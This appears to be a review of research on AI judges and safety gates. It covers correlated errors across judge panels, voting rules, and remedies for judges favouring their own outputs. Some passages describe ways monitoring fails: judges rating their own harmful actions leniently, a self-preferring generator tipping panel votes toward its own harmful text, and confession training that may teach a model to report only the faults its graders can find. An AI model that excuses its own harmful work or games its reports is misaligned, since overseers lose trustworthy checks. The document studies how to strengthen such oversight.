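Nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, classified whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference answer. The average correlation between the judges was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

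Agreement within this panel was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings, since many of the items divided human opinion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices, it was worth 1.99.

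Choosing one judge from each family didn't make the votes independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44. However, Kohli's panel contained only two same-family pairs, and Kim and colleagues found a clearer effect of having the same developer.

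The best single judge also matched or beat the panel. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84.2 percent accurate, compared with 77.7 percent for the panel. This is consistent with the earlier result from Verga and colleagues, who compared a panel with one particular large judge. A developer needs correct answers for at least some items to know which panel member is best. Without those answers, using a panel protects against choosing a bad judge.

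Judges' errors overlap more in some panels than in others. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

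### Majority votes and single flags

A panel's voting rule determines how its members' errors combine. With three judges, a majority rule blocks a text if at least two flag it, while an any-flag rule blocks it if at least one does. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of model-written database queries, describes an equivalent of the any-flag rule, accepting a query only when every judge approves it, and considers this suitable where safety comes first.

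The table covers three judges that each miss 20 percent of harmful texts and flag 5 percent of harmless ones. In the partly shared case, they all give the same verdict for the same reason on 40 percent of texts and decide independently on the rest, which produces a correlation of 0.4.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, partly shared errors | False alarms, partly shared errors |
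|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Any flag blocks | 0.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, while the any-flag rule nearly eliminates misses but almost triples false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 replies of which 20 are harmful, the any-flag rule would on average let through fewer than one harmful reply but block about 140 harmless ones. A majority vote would let through about two harmful replies and block about seven harmless ones. If all the errors coincide, the panel performs exactly like one judge under either rule.

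Shared errors weaken the any-flag rule more than the table suggests, because a single judge can also catch more harm if it is set to flag more readily. Under the usual signal detection model, one judge set to flag 10.6 percent of harmless texts would miss about 10.8 percent of harmful ones. Three judges with partly shared errors miss 8.5 percent at the same false alarm rate, so the two extra judges lower the miss rate by only about 2 percentage points. If the judges' errors were independent, the gain would be much larger. At a false alarm rate of 14.3 percent, three judges would miss 0.8 percent of harmful texts, compared with 7.8 percent for one judge.

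The voting rule also determines how much damage a self-preferring judge can do. In a majority vote of five, a generator on the panel can break a tie among the other four in favour of its own harmful text. Under the any-flag rule, its approval never cancels another judge's flag, so adding it to the panel can reduce misses but not increase them, though it may add false alarms.

If every judge passes a harmful text, no voting rule will catch it. Hossain and colleagues found that when only some judges share an error, the best voting method depends on whether most of the judges share it or only a small group does. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how widely errors are shared, and choosing the voting method before grading new material.

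### A weaker independent judge or a stronger related one

If the new judge replaces the generator as the only judge, its miss rate on the generator's outputs matters most. On code, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 57.9 percent of unrelated models' failures, while GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0 percent of its own. Llama 4 Maverick would therefore probably be a worse judge of GPT-5's programs than GPT-5 is, even though the two models are unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like a better replacement because it wrongly passed 16.6 percent of unrelated models' failures, although that average includes failures from weaker generators, which are easier to spot.

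A judge that misses few failures can still be inaccurate. Qwen3 235B wrongly passed only 7.6 percent of unrelated models' failures, but just 65 percent of its verdicts on code were correct. Most of its errors must therefore have been false alarms, so a developer who relied on it would reject many working programs.

The choice of judge can change if the new judge is added as a second check and either judge can block an output. The better judge is then the one that catches more of the harm the generator misses. In these invented examples, the generator misses 20 percent of the harm in its own outputs.

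| Additional judge | Misses on its own | Correlation with the generator's errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, related | 10% | 0.6 | 9.2% |
| Weaker, independent family | 30% | 0.1 | 7.8% |
| Weaker, independent family | 30% | 0.4 | 13.3% |

The related judge makes far fewer mistakes, but nearly all of its misses are texts that the generator also missed. The weaker judge is more useful as a second check only if its correlation with the generator is below about 0.17. The lowest correlation among the 36 pairs of judges that Kohli tested was 0.16, so a judge from another family may often be above that threshold. Correlations on harm verdicts could be higher or lower.

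A developer with human ratings can also keep the stronger related judge and correct its scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the family bonus and subtracting it, which can repair average scores on a benchmark. This is less suitable for a safety gate, where the bias may be concentrated in a few borderline harmful texts and a uniform correction would mostly adjust verdicts that were already right.

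A developer can also measure the overlap directly by having people identify a sample of the generator's harmful outputs and counting how many both judges pass. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If both judges pass 8 of 100 harmful outputs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent, which is too wide to choose between any of the three judges in the table.

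## Changing what the judge sees and how it is asked

A developer without a suitable second judge can change the first judge's prompt, the text it reads or the model itself. Each change targets a different suspected cause of the bias, and researchers have tested most of these changes only on judgments of quality.

| Remedy | What changes | Suspected cause | Verdicts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or paraphrases | The wording of an answer | Recognition or familiar wording | Correctness |
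| Fresh context | Where the output appears in the prompt | Self-attribution from the layout | Correctness and harm |
| Separate dimensions | The question put to the judge | One impression that decides the whole verdict | Quality |
| Activation steering | The judge's internal activity | A pattern of activity that accompanies unearned votes | Quality |
| Reasoning first | What the judge writes before its verdict | Hasty or uncertain verdicts | Correctness, quality and harm |

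### Replacing a few words

If judges favour text because they recognise it, disguising that text should make them fairer. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders, and the researchers discarded comparisons in which the order changed the verdict. They also kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so they could tell when a judge had voted for the wrong one.

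Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms. It did not replace very common words or words that appeared in the question, and the rival's answer stayed the same. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer, before | After | Change in self-recognition, in points | Change in accuracy on all pairs |
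|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | −1.2 | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | −1.1 | +2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | −3.3 | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | −3.3 | +0.1% |

The synonyms removed only 4 to 9 percent of these judges' unearned votes. Clumsier writing doesn't seem to explain the drop. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions, five people to each pair, and saw no difference in quality. The same synonyms also changed judges' votes much less when both answers came from other models.

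The effect on accuracy depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. Accuracy on all pairs rose for six of the nine judges, but it fell by 2.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 was biased towards its own answers, giving them a win rate of 73 percent when the correct rate was 66 percent. But because its own answer was right in most pairs, it loses more right verdicts than it gains if the synonyms make it slightly less favourable to its own answers in general.

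The researchers attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Across the cases where the judge was wrong, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Mistral improved the most, yet it identified its own answer in only 8.3 percent of cases before the change and 7.1 percent after.

Familiarity could produce the same improvement. Suppose a 50-token reason has a perplexity of 2 for the judge, and the synonyms replace two tokens that had a probability of 0.5 with two that have a probability of 0.01. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 2.3. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores would then score the answer slightly lower, whether or not it had recognised the answer as its own.

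The raw votes may also overstate how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the QuALITY task with other models' wrong answers as a control. Among the original judges, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 7.6 points less often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout chose its own 6.5 points more often.

### Removing the difference in style

Replacing two words with synonyms leaves most of an answer's style in place, so the researchers then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, which made both answers sound like the judge's own. They expected self-preference to fall further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and voted for their own wrong answers more often.

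The researchers attribute this to the judge voting for the option it agrees with when it has no stylistic cues. To compare the effects of style and agreement, they had the judge and its rival each write the argument for the other's option. After this swap, the three strongest judges were more likely to choose the rival's option when it was correct, but the weaker judges became less accurate.

Alternatively, the paraphrases may have been worse arguments. A judge that had chosen a different option might drop a detail that supported the rival's choice, and the human quality check covered the synonyms. Either way, disguising the style can't correct a judge that misread the passage once and misreads it again. The same would apply to a judge that overlooked a danger when it wrote a text, although these experiments didn't ask judges to assess harm.

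A smaller test used programs from MBPP+, the set of short programming tasks. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote programs by two Llama models in a different style, for example by replacing a loop with a single expression, and the researchers discarded the 2 percent that no longer gave the same output. In cases where Llama 3.3 70B had written a faulty program and GPT-3.5 Turbo a working one, Llama's accuracy as a judge rose from 22.7 to 54.5 percent after the rewriting. Its self-recognition in those cases also rose slightly, from 13.6 to 14.3 percent, so weaker recognition can't explain the improvement.

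Some of the code results appear to come from very few programs. One comparison went from 66.67 to 83.33 percent, which matches four and then five correct verdicts out of six. The synonym test altered only the judge's own answer, and the paraphrase test altered only the rival's. A benchmark would have to disguise every model's answers in the same way, but the researchers list the effect of altering both answers as an open question.

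### Moving the output into a fresh context

Self-attribution bias comes from the layout of the conversation, so Khullar and colleagues recommend that the developer open a new conversation, put the transcript and the action in a user message, and ask for the rating there, rather than asking the model a follow-up question about what it has just done. On patches, this could return the AUROC to the 0.99 they measured in a fresh context.

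The main drawback of a fresh context is the extra computation. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value cache, which a follow-up question can reuse but a fresh context can't. With a transcript of 50,000 tokens and a question of 200, the model would process 50,200 tokens instead of 200. The difference shrinks when a judge checks many steps in a row, because the developer can keep the judge's own conversation cached and add only the latest step. A judge in a fresh context may also lack information it needs to decode an encoded output.

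Asking the judge to be fair is easier, but there is little sign that it helps. Khullar and colleagues tried instructions such as "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly" in the fresh context, and the ratings changed only slightly. That result doesn't show how such instructions would affect ratings in the original conversation, where the bias is strongest.

This remedy has the most direct evidence on harm, because the layout changed ratings of insecure patches, risky computer use and leaked documents as well as ratings of correctness. However, Khullar and colleagues kept only patches that had followed the planted unsafe advice, so their patch test can show that a judge in a fresh context misses fewer unsafe patches, but not how many safe ones it would flag. A safety gate needs to be tested for both. The study also didn't cover long conversations with many steps, or transcripts shortened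 to save space.

A fresh context doesn't remove a preference that comes from the text itself. In the synonym experiment, judges read both answers in a user's message with no indication of who wrote them, and the stronger judges still overrated their own answers.

### Splitting the verdict into dimensions

When a judge gives only an overall verdict, one impression can decide it. For instance, a judge that favors an answer's layout may also rate the answer as more accurate and logical. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the judge choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen at least three times won. They again showed the judge each pair in both orders.

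The method reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average in four judges that had strongly favoured their own answers on pairs of equal quality. Self-preference was measured by $\beta$, the rate at which a judge consistently picks its own answer minus a baseline from other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat improved by far the most. Its $\beta$ fell by 69.9 percent, from 0.307 to about 0.09.

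The other three judges therefore improved much less than the average suggests. If 31.5 percent is the average of the four percentages, the other three judges' bias fell by about 19 percent on average. If it is the fall in the four judges' average bias, the other three's combined bias fell by only about 10 percent. Yang and colleagues' wording fits the second reading slightly better but doesn't settle the question.

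They also describe the baseline in two ways. In one passage, the judge names the better answer. In another, it scores each answer separately on the five dimensions and averages the scores. If the second description is correct, the baseline already splits the verdict by dimension, so the improvement would have to come from comparing the answers side by side.

$\beta$ can also drop without the judge becoming fairer. The measure counts only verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places. Suppose the new procedure makes a random 30 percent of those verdicts depend on the order. The judge's rate for its own answers and the baseline would both shrink by 30 percent, and so would $\beta$, although the judge favoured itself as much as before. To rule this out, a reader needs to know how consistent the judges were under each procedure.

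Yang and colleagues report that the judges' ability to spot the better answer remained "comparable", but they give no figure in that discussion. They measured it on pairs whose quality scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Those are easy cases, so the check would not reveal a loss of accuracy on close ones. They also acknowledge that the procedure costs more to run.

The test used 100 everyday prompts and did not include harm verdicts. A safety check would need a different voting rule, because accuracy gets only one of the five votes, so a clear, detailed and well-organised answer with a dangerous error could still win by four votes to one. If the judge instead rated several kinds of harm separately and blocked the text on any one of them, good writing could no longer offset a dangerous error, but the false alarm rate would probably rise.

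### Steering the judge's internal activity

The remedies so far change what goes into the judge. Activation steering changes what happens inside it. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these numbers while the judge gives biased verdicts and again while it gives unbiased ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a list of small adjustments that point from the first pattern toward the second. In symbols, with $\bar{h}$ for the average activations at one layer,

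$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{unbiased}}-\bar{h}_{\text{biased}}, \qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The researchers add $v$, scaled by a multiplier $\alpha$, to the judge's activations $h$ as it gives a new verdict. This leaves the judge's weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who can reach a model only through a company's API can't use the method.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, applied this to Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own summaries of XSUM news articles with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which summary was better. The researchers built some vectors by averaging, as above. They built others by optimisation, adjusting the vector to make Llama more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. They made both kinds from prompts that hid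 who wrote the summaries and from prompts that revealed it.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, in this case the panel's choice. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original vote. Its last column applies those rates to an invented set of 100 comparisons. In that set, the judge starts with 80 correct verdicts, 50 for itself and 30 for the rival, and 20 incorrect verdicts for itself.

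| Method | Unearned self-votes reversed | Deserved self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed | Correct verdicts afterwards, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 49 |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 47 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |

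The paper emphasises that three of the four vectors reversed 97 percent of the unearned votes. The averaged vectors also reversed nearly all the deserved ones but left most votes for the rival unchanged, so they mostly turned a judge that favoured itself into one that favoured GPT-3.5. In the invented example, every vector makes the judge less accurate, and only fine-tuning improves it, by 2 verdicts in 100. Even that gain may be overstated, because the paper describes training on all the examples in the three groups, which may include the test examples.

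A prompt that warned the judge about its bias reversed none of the unearned votes. The paper's other two figures for this prompt are hard to interpret because they imply that the warning reversed every deserved self-vote. They would make more sense if they showed the share of votes that stayed the same.

The labels are a more serious problem. People checked 283 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 80.2 percent of them overall, but with only 43.8 percent of those in the unearned group, where the panel thought the judge had chosen the worse summary. By their standard, reversing nearly all of the judge's votes in that group could have created more errors than it removed.

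Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that unearned and deserved self-preference may involve different directions in the model's activity, or a pattern too complex for one vector. The simplest interpretation is that the averaged vectors capture a choice of GPT-3.5's summary, whatever the reason for it. A better vector would have to come from cases that separate unearned from deserved self-preference, such as pairs in which the judge favours its own bad summary over a rival's but doesn't favour an equally bad summary by someone else. The experiment covers only one small judge and one kind of text, and it provides no evidence about harm.

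### Rewarding a model for reporting its faults

Confession training asks the model to admit faults in its own work and rewards it for doing so honestly. This reward is separate from the reward for the task. If the two were combined, a model could lose points by admitting that it had taken a shortcut, and training might teach it not to admit shortcuts.

Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as an example of monitoring that implicitly presents the judged material as the judge's own. A confession comes after the model's own work, in the position where their judges were most lenient. Training might overcome this leniency by rewarding the model for reporting faults it would otherwise excuse, but it might also teach the model to report only the faults its graders can find. Khullar and colleagues did not test a model trained this way.

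For a direct comparison, independent reviewers would take a set of harmful and harmless actions by the trained model and measure how many harmful actions it failed to confess and how many the same model missed when it read the actions in a fresh context. Including harmless actions would reveal any false confessions, which could otherwise look like an improvement.

### Reasoning before the verdict

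Many developers ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it decides, but the evidence on whether this reduces self-preference looks contradictory. Chen and colleagues reported a clear benefit on problems with checkable answers. They compared judges that gave a verdict immediately, judges that first wrote a step-by-step argument, and models trained to reason at length. On mathematics and factual questions, judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and the models trained to reason at length did so least often. The relative improvement was larger in mathematics and code than on factual questions.

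Part of that comparison changes more than the amount of reasoning. The models that reasoned at length were versions of Llama and Qwen further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. That training could have made them better at mathematics or changed how they compared answers, regardless of how long they reasoned. The comparison between an immediate verdict and a short argument doesn't have this problem, because the same model gave both.

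When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for hard questions, reasoning no longer consistently reduced self-preference. It tended to increase the excess self-preference of Qwen judges, and of judges in general on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers 50 percent of the time. If reasoning lowers these rates to 40 and 20 percent, the judge chooses its own wrong answers a third less often, but the gap between the two rates doubles from 10 to 20 points. This helps a developer who uses the model to check its own answers, but on a benchmark it gives the model a larger unfair advantage over other models that make equally bad mistakes.

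The evidence that reasoning reduces bias is weaker where no program can check the answer. When Yang and colleagues had their four judges explain their reasoning on pairs of equal quality, the bias was sometimes slightly higher than when the judges gave no explanation. Among their 20 models, the version of Qwen3 235B trained to reason had a bias of 0.124, compared with 0.090 for the other version. The two versions wrote different answers, so this difference could come from their style as much as from their reasoning. Pombal and colleagues also found no consistent gain from reasoning. Tsui's reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own turns, but his test did not involve verdicts.

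In the one small test on harm verdicts, Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning when rating the risk of code. A higher limit reduced self-attribution bias in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that long reasoning between the action and the rating makes the task more like grading someone else's work. If so, a fresh context would achieve the same separation more directly.
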